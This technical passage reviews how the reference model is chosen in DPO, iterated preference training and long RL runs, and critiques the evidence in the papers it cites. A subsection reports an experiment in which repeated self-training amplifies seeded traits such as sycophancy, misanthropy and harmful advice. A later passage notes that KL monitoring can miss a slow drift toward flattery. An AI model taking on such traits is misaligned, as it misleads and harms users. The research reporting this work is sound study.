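Why would training not correct this later? Let m be the implicit reward of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one. The loss on a pair is −log σ(m), and its second derivative with respect to the policy's weights is

σ(m)·σ(−m)·∇m∇mᵀ − σ(−m)·∇²m

Both terms contain σ(−m), which is 0.5 at the start, when m = 0, and about 0.018 when m = 4. The gradient contains the same factor, so the loss around a pair flattens as training separates its two responses. Gorbatovski and colleagues hypothesize that if the probabilities of both responses start falling early, this flatness makes the fall hard to reverse. Resetting the reference to the current policy returns m to zero for every pair, which restores the factor to 0.5 and brings back the gradient and curvature.

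Algebra shows that resetting the reference restores the curvature, but the claim that this reverses the fall is a conjecture. A flat loss slows movement in every direction, including the harmful one. The argument is stronger across pairs than within one. If training on other pairs lowers the probability of a preferred response whose own margin is already large, that pair's gradient is too small to counter the drop much, and a reset makes the gradient larger again. Even then, the gradient acts on the ratio, and the table above shows that the ratio can improve while the probability falls.

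IPO fits this argument poorly. Gorbatovski and colleagues acknowledge that part of its curvature doesn't vanish as training proceeds, yet IPO gained more than DPO from a moving reference in their largest test. A simpler explanation is that resets help IPO by letting the policy move further from the original reference. IPO trains log(π/ρ) to be exactly 1/(2β) higher for the preferred response than for the rejected one. Each reset adds another 1/(2β) to this target, measured from the original reference, so k completed rounds have the same target as a single run at β/k.

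*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) also justifies TR-DPO by claiming that a growing KL penalty eventually dominates the loss. That makes sense in reinforcement learning, where the penalty competes with the reward, but DPO's loss has no separate penalty term and shrinks as the margin grows.

Gorbatovski and colleagues tested a moving reference on a tiny recurrent network that could produce nine sequences of actions. They fine-tuned it on three of the sequences, then trained it for 200 steps on one preference pair, and repeated this with 100 random seeds. Under DPO with a fixed reference, some probability moved to the seven sequences outside the pair. With a moving reference, those seven lost probability and the preferred sequence gained it. IPO behaved the same way, but KTO didn't show this over-optimization even with a fixed reference. One of the seven sequences came from the fine-tuning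 data, so the test partly counts it as success when the network loses something it had learned.

### How often the reference moved

TR-DPO has a hard update, which resets the reference to the current policy every τ steps, and a soft update, which averages the reference with the current policy, giving the policy weight α. Gorbatovski and colleagues settled on τ = 512 and α = 0.6 for the Pythia models, and τ = 32 and α = 0.8 for Llama 3.

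The number of resets these intervals produced depends on the length of each run, which follows from the dataset size and the batch size of 128. Training on Anthropic-HH, a set of dialogues rated for helpfulness and harmlessness, took about 1,256 steps, so τ = 512 gave two resets. Training on Reddit summaries took about 573 steps, so the same interval gave one reset, and any benefit from it came in the last 60 or so steps, when the learning rate was already far into its decline. The Llama runs took about 477 steps and had 14 resets.

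The soft updates are harder to interpret. According to the paper, they happen at every step. With α = 0.8, the reference would then trail the policy by about a quarter of a step. This setting worked well, even though resetting the reference more often than every 16 steps made training unstable. With α = 0.1, the reference would trail by about nine steps, close to the average lag with resets every 16 steps, but the two settings scored 17.2 and 26.4 respectively on one benchmark. These results would make more sense if the averaging happened only at intervals, which is how *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* describes the method for TRL, a software library for training language models.

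Either version costs little. For DPO, training took 3% to 4% longer, though the reference has to stay in memory throughout.

### Results on Pythia and Llama

For the Pythia models, GPT-4 compared responses from each moving-reference method with those from its frozen-reference counterpart on 500 test prompts. At 2.8 billion parameters, TR-DPO with α = 0.6 beat plain DPO on both tasks, winning 42.4% of comparisons and losing 32.4% on dialogue, and winning 46.4% and losing 41.8% on summaries. At 6.9 billion parameters, the same setting lost to plain DPO on both tasks, by 35.0% to 40.6% on dialogue and 40.0% to 47.8% on summaries. Across three model sizes, two tasks and both kinds of update, TR-DPO lost to DPO in 4 of 12 cases. With IPO and KTO included, the moving reference lost in 11 of 36.

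Poorly chosen update schedules hurt performance much more than good ones improved it. On the 2.8-billion-parameter model, resetting the reference every 64 steps lost to plain DPO 51.0% to 29.6% on dialogue, and α = 0.8 lost 75.4% to 19.0% on summaries. With KTO, resetting every 64 steps lost 88.0% of the dialogue comparisons and won 2.6%. Gorbatovski and colleagues report that their chosen settings significantly beat DPO on both tasks at this size, but the p-values for summaries were just below 0.05, after they had tried 12 settings on the test prompts.

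The Llama 3 results are stronger. The "Base" runs start from an 8-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on public chat data, and the "Instruct" runs start from Meta's chat model. AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard report percentage win rates judged by GPT-4, and the AlpacaEval figures below are corrected for response length.

| | Base, AlpacaEval 2 | Base, Arena-Hard | Instruct, AlpacaEval 2 | Instruct, Arena-Hard |
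|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 18.2 | 15.9 | 40.3 | 32.6 |
| TR-DPO, averaged | 27.3 | 21.3 | 43.5 | 34.7 |
| TR-DPO, resets | 27.7 | 20.2 | 42.8 | 32.4 |
| IPO | 14.4 | 17.8 | 35.6 | 30.5 |
| TR-IPO, averaged | 29.5 | 19.4 | 43.6 | 33.8 |
| TR-IPO, resets | 28.1 | 21.1 | 42.6 | 34.5 |
| KTO | 14.2 | 12.5 | 33.1 | 26.4 |
| TR-KTO, averaged | 14.7 | 14.9 | 37.9 | 29.2 |
| TR-KTO, resets | 16.5 | 14.3 | 41.3 | 30.9 |

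DPO with resets raised the Base model's score by 9.5 points, far more than the standard deviation of 0.8. On Arena-Hard, where the confidence intervals are about ±2 points, the Base model gained 4.3 points and the Instruct model gained nothing.

Gorbatovski and colleagues did not treat the two sides of this comparison equally. They copied the scores for plain DPO, IPO and KTO from an earlier paper by Meng, Xia and Chen, whose set-up they had replicated. For the moving reference, they tried eight values of α and five of τ on the Base model, using AlpacaEval 2 itself. The table shows the best values from these trials for DPO and IPO. With α = 0.2, the moving reference scored 16.8, below plain DPO.

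An untuned β can make DPO look worse than it is. *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Liu and Cohan, 2024) varied only β and kept the reference frozen. On AlpacaEval 2, its 7-billion-parameter Mistral model scored 14.0 at the usual β of 0.1 and 16.3 at β = 0.01. ORPO, a method without a reference model, had seemed better than DPO because it scored 14.7, while a well-known DPO model trained at β = 0.1 scored 13.4. Tuning β reversed that ranking. The 2.3-point gain from tuning is still much smaller than the 9.5-point difference in the Llama result, so an untuned β may not explain all of that difference, but results from a different model can't show how much it does explain.

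A further weakness is that GPT-4 both scored the responses in UltraFeedback, the source of the Base model's preference pairs, and judged the benchmarks. On AlpacaEval 2, it also wrote the opponent's answers. If a policy learned to exploit GPT-4's preferences, its win rate would rise even if its answers were no better. Liu and colleagues note that such judges are inconsistent and favour their own outputs, and Gorbatovski and colleagues list their dependence on GPT-4 as a limitation.

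Scores on tests with known answers did not rise comparably. On MixEval, a collection of such tests, the Base model averaged 71.2 with DPO and 71.1 or 71.3 with TR-DPO. Its score on MATH, a set of competition problems, fell from 54.8 with DPO to 52.3 with averaging and 51.3 with resets. The Instruct model scored 61.0 on MATH before preference training, 65.2 with DPO, 59.0 with averaging and 51.6 with resets. These losses, which a rising win rate would conceal, may be partly noise, since IPO's results were more mixed and some parts of MixEval seem to contain only a handful of questions.

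### Quality at equal distance from the start

A moving reference and a smaller β both let the policy move further from the original model. A smaller β also preserves curvature, because the same change in probabilities produces a smaller m. If TR-DPO only let the policy move further, lowering β would be a simpler way to get the same result.

Gorbatovski and colleagues trained the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model at several values of β, with frozen and moving references, and measured every policy's KL from the original model. GPT-4 rated responses to 150 provocative prompts from 1 to 10 for coherence, correctness, detail, helpfulness and harmlessness. At low KL, the methods scored about the same. As KL grew, ratings for plain DPO began to fall sooner, while DPO with a moving reference (TR-DPO) reached a higher peak and had better average ratings at the same KL. IPO and KTO followed the same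 pattern. Since no β for plain DPO matched TR-DPO's ratings, they conclude that lowering β is not enough to get the benefit of a moving reference.

TR-DPO at β = 0.03 ended up about as far from the original model as plain DPO at β = 0.01. The β/k rule predicts this for the version with resets, because two resets divide the run into three rounds. The match may be a coincidence, since the rule assumes that every round reaches its optimum. The rule also predicts that the final policies will be the same, but they differed. TR-DPO got higher ratings and gave more probability to both the preferred and the rejected responses, so less probability had moved to text outside the dataset. Gorbatovski and colleagues infer that preventing this shift matters more than making rejected responses rare. TR-DPO's responses were also generally shorter than plain DPO's at a similar KL, although one run with averaging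 at β = 0.01 started repeating words.

This is the best evidence that a moving reference does more than weaken the penalty, but it covers only one small model. Gorbatovski and colleagues also chose the α and τ values for this comparison because they had already significantly outperformed DPO on the same ratings. They report no such comparison for Llama 3, where the gains were largest and 14 resets would have loosened the constraint far more than two.

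### A near-tie under a gold reward model

Ackermann and colleagues compared DPO and TR-DPO on Reddit summaries without using GPT-4. A gold reward model relabelled the preference data and also scored the results, so the labels and the evaluation used the same measure of quality. The table shows how often the reward model preferred the policy's summary to the reference summary in the dataset.

| Policy | Before preference training | DPO | TR-DPO |
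|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 17.8% | 45.9% | 45.5% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 25.6% | 68.0% | 66.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 16.4% | 48.5% | 49.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 28.1% | 71.6% | 73.4% |

DPO did better than TR-DPO on both Pythia models and worse on both Qwen models, but never by more than two points. In the same experiments, resets usually helped a lot in reinforcement learning with a reward model. Ackermann and colleagues speculate that resets work there by steering the policy away from sharp peaks in the reward model's scores, where high rewards tend to be errors. DPO has no reward model and so no such peaks. If so, resets would address different problems in DPO and in reinforcement learning, since likelihood displacement does not arise when the policy trains on its own responses.

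The near-tie is a problem for the curvature argument, which predicts a benefit wherever plain DPO causes displacement. But Ackermann and colleagues did not report how far the preferred responses' probabilities fell, so plain DPO may have caused little displacement. They also did not report a search over TR-DPO's settings, and a poorly chosen update interval can easily erase its advantage. Still, the two papers disagree less than they seem to. On the same task, Gorbatovski and colleagues found that TR-DPO led by only about five points with Pythia 2.8B, so the large gains are confined to Llama 3 and to benchmarks that GPT-4 judges.

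### Strength and choice of a frozen reference

Liu and colleagues had already shown that a frozen reference can be too strong, too weak or the wrong model. Before training, their Mistral model gave the preferred response the higher probability in 43.5% of pairs. After DPO at β = 0.1, its implicit reward ranked 71.8% of pairs correctly, but its probabilities ranked only 49.5% correctly. The implicit reward measures improvement over the reference, so a policy can achieve a low loss while favouring the same wrong responses as the reference. At β = 0.005, the probabilities ranked 70.4% of pairs correctly, but the AlpacaEval score fell to 12.4, and a second model, Tulu 2, degenerated.

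When the policy was constrained only weakly to the reference, the damage was concentrated in a few tokens. The policy cut the probability of some of them by a factor of thousands, especially the end-of-response token, so its answers grew longer. A penalty on whole responses does little to prevent this. Removing the reference entirely was worse. The best such run on Mistral scored 12.8, with answers about twice as long as those of the best DPO run.

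Liu and colleagues also replaced the reference with a stronger model and kept that one frozen. With Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 as the reference, which shares the policy's base model, the Mistral policy scored 20.3, compared with 16.3 when its own starting model was the reference. The best β was 1, about a hundred times larger than before, so the better reference allowed a much stronger constraint. The policy still did not surpass this reference, which scored 20.6. Llama-3-70B-Instruct scored 34.4 but was a worse reference for Mistral than Mistral's own starting model. For Tulu 2, which descends from Llama 2, Llama-3-70B-Instruct was a better reference than Tulu 2's own starting model, by 11.2 to 10.5, while Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 left Tulu 2 below its score before training. Liu and colleagues suspect that a reference has to resemble the policy to be useful, but they had no reliable way to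 measure the resemblance.

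## Iterated preference optimization with the last round as reference

In the previous section's experiments, the responses in the dataset stayed the same while the policy changed. Iterated preference optimization replaces them every round. The current model writes several responses to each prompt, a judge or a rule ranks them, and DPO trains the model on pairs of better and worse ones. The trained model then starts the next round, usually as both the new policy and the new reference.

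Each round involves three choices that can be made separately: which model generates the responses, which weights training starts from, and which model serves as the reference. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) cites a version of IPO that trains on fresh responses from the current policy but keeps a fixed reference. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) uses one setting to mix the frozen and current models into a reference and another to mix old and new sources of responses. Many experiments change two or three of these choices at once, which makes it hard to tell what the reference contributed.

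### Self-rewarding language models

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) built the best-known early form of the loop, in which the model also grades its own responses. They fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of grading to produce the first model, M1. For each new prompt, M1 wrote four responses and scored each three times on a five-point scale. The responses with the highest and lowest average scores formed a pair. DPO on 3,964 such pairs produced M2, which then generated and graded the responses for the 6,942 pairs used to train M3.

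The paper's main text does not specify which model serves as the DPO reference. *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* (Pang, Yuan and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up by much the same group, uses the previous round's model as the reference and describes its method as a simpler instance of the same scheme.

Among other measures of progress, Yuan and colleagues had GPT-4 compare pairs of responses to 256 test prompts. GPT-4 judged each pair in both orders, and they counted the pair as a tie if the two judgments disagreed. The "SFT baseline" is Llama 2 70B fine-tuned only on the human-written answers.

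| | M1 | M2 | M3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins–losses against previous round | – | 55.5–11.7% | 47.7–12.5% |
| Wins–losses against SFT baseline | 30.5–30.9% | 49.2–14.5% | 62.5–9.8% |
| AlpacaEval 2, win rate over GPT-4 Turbo | 9.9% | 15.4% | 20.4% |
| Agreement with human rankings, as a judge | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| Average response length | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 60.3 | 59.3 | 57.7 |
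| ARC-Challenge (science questions) | 57.5 | 54.5 | 53.1 |
| Natural Questions (factual questions) | 35.5 | 33.1 | 31.9 |

The gains over the SFT baseline and GPT-4 Turbo are more informative than the wins over the previous round, because those two models stayed fixed. But responses more than doubled in length, and Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that length correlates with judged quality. They also did their own blind comparison of responses to 50 prompts and found the same ordering of the three models. Scores on the three tests with known answers fell in both DPO rounds, which win rates alone would not have shown. The losses were small, and the score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, stayed at about 69.3.

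The improvement in judging may not last. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) reran the self-rewarding method for four rounds with length control. The judge's agreement with people went from 63.0% to 64.1%, then fell to 60.2% and rose to 61.5%.

Pang and colleagues checked solutions against an answer key instead of using a judge. Their model, the chat version of Llama 2 70B, wrote 30 solutions to each GSM8K training problem, and each training pair combined a correct solution with an incorrect one. Accuracy on the test set rose from 55.6% to 73.1%, 78.0%, 81.1% and 81.6% over four rounds. Doubling the number of pairs in a single round gave only 74.8%, so the second round's benefit did not come from extra data alone. Their loss included a term that directly raises the probability of the correct solution. Without it, one round of DPO reached only 61.8%, and the correct solutions became less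 likely, which is the displacement described in the previous section.

### Frozen and last-round references compared

None of these results show whether updating the reference helped, but Xiong, Shi and colleagues (2024) tested this directly in *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning*. They first taught Gemma-1.1-it-7B to solve mathematics problems by writing Python code and reading the output. They then ran three rounds of DPO, with about 20,000 problems per round and 30 attempts at each, pairing a correct attempt with an incorrect one. One run kept the supervised model as the reference throughout, and three others used the previous round's model.

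| Reference | KL coefficient β | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (supervised model, before DPO) | – | 77.5 | 46.1 |
| Frozen | 0.1 | 79.9 | 48.0 |
| Last round | 0.01 | 81.7 | 50.1 |
| Last round | 0.1 | 83.9 | 51.2 |
| Last round | 0.5 | 82.8 | 49.7 |

At the same β, the last-round reference led by 4.0 points on GSM8K and 3.2 on MATH. A weaker overall constraint does not obviously explain this. By the β/k rule, three rounds at β = 0.5 with a moving reference are equivalent to a frozen reference at about 0.17, a tighter hold than the frozen run's 0.1, and they still gave better results. (The rule is only a rough guide here, since the best checkpoints usually came after only 150 to 600 steps.)

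However, the frozen run's result is oddly low. Both runs use the supervised model as their reference in the first round, so they should do about equally well. The run with the moving reference scored 81.5 and 49.1 after that round, already better than the frozen run's reported result. Either the later rounds with a frozen reference undid some of the progress, or the two runs differed by chance. The 1.6-point gap on GSM8K is within the sampling error for its 1,319 test problems. Xiong and colleagues tried the frozen reference at only one value of β, so a better-tuned frozen run might have closed part of the gap.

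*Mitigating Visual Hallucinations via Semantic Curriculum Preference Optimization in MLLMs* (2025) suggests why late rounds could stall with a frozen reference. The curvature argument from the previous section may matter more here, because later rounds train on responses the starting model would rarely write, and the margins on such pairs can grow very large.

Xiong and colleagues think the two references serve different objectives. With a frozen reference, every round optimizes for the best policy near the starting model, whereas with the last round's model as reference, the loop in effect maximizes reward alone. They cite earlier work in which a stronger penalty for moving away from the starting model reduced overfitting and the forgetting of other tasks, and they expect a moving reference to do better on the tasks it trains on. Their experiment supports only the claim about trained tasks.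 They built the training problems from the training sets of GSM8K and MATH, so both tests are in-domain, and the table doesn't show what the model may have lost elsewhere. They also suspect that mathematics favours a moving reference, because checking an answer is more reliable than scoring a chat response and because correct solutions are concentrated in a small part of what a model can write.

The moving reference had a drawback within mathematics too. Xiong and colleagues report that the attempts quickly became less varied as the reference moved, while the share of correct ones rose from 47% in the first round to 76% in the last. DPO needs contrasting attempts to learn from. When all 30 attempts came from the current model, accuracy on MATH stopped improving in the third round and ended at 49.5. Taking 10 of the 30 from the previous round's model raised the final accuracy to 51.2. The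 run with β = 0.01 improved most in the first round and then gained less, which Xiong and colleagues also attribute to lost variety. These comparisons vary the sampling and β, so they don't show how much variety a frozen reference would have preserved.

Freezing the reference does not guarantee steady progress either. Yang, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal*, kept the supervised model as the reference in every round while training Llama 3 8B on new responses. With randomly chosen pairs, the win rate against GPT-4 rose for one or two rounds and then fell. With the same reference but pairs whose two responses had similar implicit rewards, the win rate rose in all three rounds.

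### Amplifying a trait

A loop can also strengthen an unintended trait. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) seeded models with a trait and then repeatedly trained them on their own outputs. The seven traits included superstitious optimism ("lucky"), a mystical and effusive tone ("bliss"), sycophancy, misanthropy and a tendency to give harmful advice ("misalignment"). GPT-4o-mini scored how strongly each model expressed its trait, from 1 to 100, on 12 ordinary prompts, such as a request for advice before a job interview. Roe and colleagues counted a trait as amplified if its score was at least 15 points above the seeded model's in the fourth cycle or later.

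Without preference training, amplification was rare and hard to reproduce. In supervised fine-tuning, each cycle trained a fresh copy of the initial model on the previous model's responses, and traits mostly faded or stayed level. The lucky trait grew when seeded with 24 examples but had nearly vanished by the sixth cycle when seeded with 26. When Roe and colleagues repeated runs that had amplified, 43 of 170 amplified again from the same seeded model, but only 1 of 170 did when they also retrained the seeded model. In a version that trained on documents instead of chat responses, 12 of 270 runs amplified.

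The DPO loop used Qwen3-4B-Instruct. In the first cycle, the preferred responses were 100 that showed the trait, and the rejected ones were the initial model's own. In each later cycle, the preferred responses came from the latest model and the rejected ones from the initial model, with no judge to check which were better. This setup represents a company that keeps updating a model for users who always prefer the newest version.

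The traits grew when weights were carried over from cycle to cycle. Bliss and lucky increased strongly, in some runs until they reached an extreme, while misanthropy rose moderately and misalignment barely rose. Lucky increased in every run with 80 or more pairs per cycle, across β values from 0.025 to 0.4. The judge found that most of these models stayed coherent, and their choice of words became less predictable, so they had not simply collapsed into a stock answer. But their sentences became much shorter, and three runs with many pairs and a small β lost coherence. The amplification worries Roe and colleagues more than their other results because a model can become much more biased while still seeming to work.

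When each cycle restarted from the initial model, amplification almost disappeared. It occurred only with a constant learning rate and a large dataset, and even then it stopped after the second cycle. Roe and colleagues therefore recommend limiting how many rounds of DPO build on one another.

The experiment does not show whether the reference was responsible. In both versions, the reference was the model each cycle started from, so carrying the weights over also moved the reference, while restarting kept it fixed. No run carried the weights over while keeping the initial model as the reference.

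The exact solution gives some idea of what such a run would do. Suppose the preferred responses come from a distribution p and the rejected ones from q. For any two responses y and y′, the odds that y is the preferred one are p(y)·q(y′) to p(y′)·q(y). DPO fits these odds, so at its optimum the implicit reward is log(p/q), apart from a constant, and the policy is proportional to ρ·(p/q)^(1/β). In Roe and colleagues' loop, p is the previous model πⱼ₋₁ and q is the initial model π₀. Writing dⱼ for log(πⱼ/π₀), and again ignoring constants,

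dⱼ = (1 + 1/β) · dⱼ₋₁ if the reference is the previous model

dⱼ = (1/β) · dⱼ₋₁ if the reference is the initial model

If training reached the optimum in each cycle, then at β = 0.1 each cycle would multiply the model's departure from the start by 11 with a moving reference and by 10 with a frozen one. At β = 0.4, the factors would still be 3.5 and 2.5, so fully optimized runs should amplify the trait with either reference. The restarted runs mostly did not, which implies that training stopped far short of the optimum, as expected after a single pass over at most 160 pairs in the main runs. The starting weights matter a lot in such short training, because a model that carries its weights over adds each small change to the earlier ones, while a restarted model loses them.

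This suggests that the weights matter more, but only an experiment could settle it. A frozen reference would probably slow the growth, because a model that already favours its own responses over the initial model's starts each cycle with a positive margin and so a smaller gradient. Carrying the weights over is not enough by itself to cause amplification, since Roe and colleagues also trained one model continuously on its own documents, without DPO, and found none.

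### Noisy preferences and merged references

People and judges sometimes mark the worse response as the better one. To see how such mistakes enter the next reference, write the reward that round t learns as r + eₜ, where eₜ is that round's error. With exact training and the last round as reference, the policy after k rounds is

πₖ ∝ π₀ · exp( (k·r + e₁ + e₂ + … + eₖ)/β )

The policy retains errors from every past round. If a mistake in the first round made a bad response three times as likely, the second round's penalty keeps the policy close to that new probability, and only contrary evidence can lower it. With a frozen reference and training on the latest round's data alone, only eₖ would remain. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel and grow roughly with √k, while the correct part grows with k. Errors that point the same way in every round, such as a bias toward long answers,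 grow as fast as the correct part.

In *TPMM-DPO*, Fu and Xue (2026) tested the effect of label noise on Llama 3.2 3B. In each of three rounds, a large reward model ranked the policy's new responses, and they then swapped a random fraction of the labels. Their remedy replaces the last-round reference with a merger of all the models so far, including the starting model. The merged weights are Σ αₜθₜ, where θₜ are the weights after round t and the shares αₜ add up to 1. They learn the shares from preference data while keeping the models fixed. The table shows how often GPT-4.1-nano preferred each policy's responses to those of the supervised starting model.

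| Labels swapped | 0% | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1, both methods | 58.2 | 56.8 | 53.0 | 50.6 | 49.2 |
| Round 2, last-round reference | 62.0 | 61.5 | 55.4 | 50.1 | 46.7 |
| Round 3, last-round reference | 63.9 | 59.7 | 53.2 | 49.0 | 42.8 |
| Round 2, merged reference | 66.1 | 62.9 | 57.4 | 51.3 | 48.5 |
| Round 3, merged reference | 70.8 | 68.4 | 58.9 | 50.1 | 46.4 |

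With clean labels, the model trained with the last-round reference improved in every round. With 10% or 30% of the labels swapped, it was worse after the third round than after the second. At 10%, the drop of 1.8 points is not much larger than the sampling error on 1,000 prompts, but on prompts from a different dataset the win rate fell from 57.4% to 51.1%, almost back to parity with the starting model. Fu and Xue also cite the decline at 70% as a sign of accumulating noise, but most labels are then wrong, so a model that learns from them correctly should get worse.

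The merged reference led by 8.7 points in the third round with 10% of labels swapped, but also by 6.9 points with none swapped, so protection from noise can't be the whole explanation. Part of the benefit may come from including the starting model in the merger, which pulls the reference back toward that model, as averaging does. Fu and Xue did not run a version with a frozen reference in every round, which would have tested this. The merging method also mattered. At 10% noise, a simple average of the models scored 63.7, while learned shares scored only 63.0 without an extra term to stop them from settling on a single model. An existing method that corrects the DPO loss for swapped labels scored 65.9, so correcting for label noise may achieve much of what changing the reference does.

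### What the KL to the last round can show

*Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (2026) proves a guarantee for the ideal loop, in which every round reaches its optimum and the reward stays the same. If π* is the policy that the preferences imply is best, then

KL(π*‖πₖ₊₁) ≤ KL(π*‖πₖ) − KL(πₖ₊₁‖πₖ)

The last term is the KL to the previous round's model, which a developer would normally monitor. Each round brings the policy closer to π* by at least that amount. This is the best case for a moving reference, since the policy never moves away from π* and no fixed anchor prevents it from getting there.

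Summing the inequality over all rounds shows that the monitored readings total at most KL(π*‖π₀). If the starting model gives the highest-reward responses a combined probability of 1%, that total is at most 4.6 nats, however many rounds there are. The readings must therefore eventually shrink toward zero. But the proof does not require the reward to be correct. If the labels favour flattery, π* is the most flattering policy, and the readings still shrink, as in the worked example in the first section.

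The per-round KL still helps catch a sudden change, such as one caused by a bad batch of labels or too high a learning rate. *ATLAS* (2026) uses an estimated KL as a gate that a newly trained model must pass before it becomes the next reference. Such a gate can block one large change but not a series of small changes in the same direction.

Fu and Xue could see the third-round decline because they compared every round with the same supervised model. Roe and colleagues likewise scored every cycle on the same 12 prompts per trait, but even a fixed test can miss the beginning of a drift. In one variant, they took the rejected responses from the model two cycles earlier. The early models' trait scores were very close to the initial model's, yet the small differences between successive models were enough for DPO to amplify the trait.

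## Resetting the reference in long reinforcement learning runs

The iterated methods of the previous section divide training into rounds, and the end of a round is an obvious time to change the reference. Reinforcement learning for reasoning models has no such breaks. The policy writes a long chain of reasoning before each answer, a program checks the answer, and the run can go on for thousands of steps while the policy drifts further from a frozen reference. Some developers drop the KL penalty from such runs, some keep the original reference, and some reset it periodically.

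### How a small penalty comes to dominate

The KL term came to dominate the loss in NVIDIA's *Scaling Up RL* (see the first section). The exact solution doesn't predict this, because the NVIDIA researchers set β to only 0.0001. Suppose the starting model solves a problem 1% of the time and a correct answer earns a reward of 1. A policy that always solves the problem, but otherwise chooses among correct solutions as the starting model did, has a KL of log 100, or 4.6 nats. The penalty lowers its reward by less than 0.0005, which is far too little to offset the gain from solving the problem.

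The trouble may lie in how the code estimates the KL. NVIDIA used the estimator that is standard in GRPO. Writing q = ρ/π for the ratio of the reference's probability to the policy's, the penalty on a sampled token is

β · (q − log q − 1)

and its derivative with respect to log π is β·(1 − q). If the policy has made a token more likely than the reference did, q is below 1, and the penalty pushes back with a strength of at most β. If the policy has made the token much less likely, q can be enormous. At β = 0.0001, the penalty's push rivals a typical push from the reward, which GRPO scales to about 1, once q reaches about 10,000. The policy rarely writes such tokens, but they can become more common as it moves away from a frozen reference, and a few of them can dominate an update. This would also produce sudden spikes in the measured KL, which the NVIDIA researchers did see, although they do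 not offer this explanation. A reset returns q to 1 for every token, so both the penalty and its derivative start again from zero.

### Runs without a penalty

Dropping the KL penalty removes the problem and saves the compute needed to run the reference. DAPO, a popular variant of GRPO, has no KL penalty, and neither does the reinforcement learning used to train the open models GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3. The usual argument is that a model learning to write long chains of reasoning has to diverge from its starting point. The NVIDIA researchers think this applies mainly to base models that have had no supervised fine-tuning. They started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which could already reason coherently, and found that a small penalty kept its outputs varied and its training stable.

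Another argument for dropping the penalty is that a program comparing final answers stays as reliable when the policy writes unfamiliar text, whereas a reward model might become less reliable. Ackermann and colleagues compared a rule with a small language model as the judge of correctness when training two sizes of Qwen 2.5 on the school mathematics problems of GSM8K. Both kinds of run also rewarded correct formatting. The table shows the percentage of test problems that each policy actually solved.

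| | Rule, 0.5B | Rule, 1.5B | Judge, 0.5B | Judge, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.0 | 37.5 | 3.0 | 37.5 |
| No penalty | 52.1 | 72.9 | 20.7 | 1.9 |
| Frozen reference | 44.2 | 72.4 | 24.2 | 55.5 |

With the rule, the penalty lowered the smaller model's score by about eight points and made almost no difference to the larger model's. With the judge, the larger model lost nearly all its ability without the penalty, even though the judge was given the correct answer. Ackermann and colleagues did not tune β for these runs and used 0.05, which is 500 times NVIDIA's value, so a weaker penalty might have lowered the smaller model's score less.

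Harmful drift can also occur when the reward comes from a reliable check. On MATH, Ackermann and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy with a rule-based reward and no reference penalty, then grouped the test problems by how often the starting model solved problems of the same topic and level. On the hardest group, accuracy rose from 11.7% to 15.2% in the first 250 steps, then fell to 14.3% by step 1,000. Accuracy also slipped in the next three groups. Only the easiest group kept improving, from 87.0% to 87.9%. Ackermann and colleagues did not test a frozen reference on MATH, so the experiment does not show whether a penalty would have prevented the decline.

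### Who resets

DeepSeek kept the KL penalty when training R1, but its 2025 paper in *Nature* describes replacing the reference with the latest policy every 400 steps. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, from November 2026, also counts Moonshot's Kimi K1.5 and K2 among the models trained with resets. Their loss has no separate penalty. It trains β·log(π/ρ) to match each response's reward minus the average reward for that prompt, where ρ is the reference, which Moonshot keeps updating. Ackermann and colleagues list K2 among the models that still use a KL penalty, so recording only whether developers kept the penalty would leave out the fact that K2's reference changes.

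Researchers were still resetting the reference in 2026. BroRL, a successor to NVIDIA's method, does this, as do some versions of KARL, a method for training agents that search for information. Other recent methods, such as A*-PO and SPO, use similar losses but keep the reference frozen.

### NVIDIA's eight runs

NVIDIA called its approach ProRL, for prolonged reinforcement learning. *Scaling Up RL* describes eight consecutive runs that took about 16,000 GPU-hours in total. The training data covered mathematics, code, science questions, logic puzzles and, from the third run, instruction following. The researchers reset the reference when scores on a mixed validation set fell sharply or stopped improving, rather than on a fixed schedule. They also monitored the KL divergence, response length and entropy.

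The first run became unstable near its end. The researchers reset the reference and the optimizer, then continued with the same data and settings, and validation scores rose again. When they extended the first run without a reset, its score on Codeforces, a set of competitive programming problems, dropped sharply. This is their closest comparison between resetting and not resetting, but they extended only one run and reset the reference and optimizer together.

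Most later runs also changed other parts of the training. The third added the instruction-following data and continued until the model began repeating answers without stopping. The fourth and fifth penalized responses that failed to end properly. The sixth and seventh doubled the number of responses per problem to 32 and included two resets, and the eighth doubled the maximum length to 16,000 tokens. By the end, the model had gained 14.7 percentage points in mathematics, 13.9 in coding and 54.8 on logic puzzles over its starting point. These gains reflect all the training changes together, so they don't measure the effect of the resets alone. Some of the puzzle gain also came from formatting, because the starting model often put its answers in a LaTeX box when the instructions asked for tags.

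The researchers give no separate reason for resetting the optimizer. A likely reason is that AdamW, the optimizer they used, keeps running averages of past gradients and their squares, and takes smaller steps when the average of the squares is large. After a KL spike, that average can stay high for hundreds of steps, so the policy would keep learning slowly even with a new reference. If so, part of the benefit may come from resetting the optimizer, and resetting it while keeping the original reference would show how much.

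### Losing the best responses while reward rises

*A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* gives a different reason for resets, which applies even when the reward is correct and training uses exact gradients. Its central quantity is coverage, the average number of attempts a model needs to produce a response with the highest possible reward. Reinforcement learning can make coverage much worse while the average reward rises.

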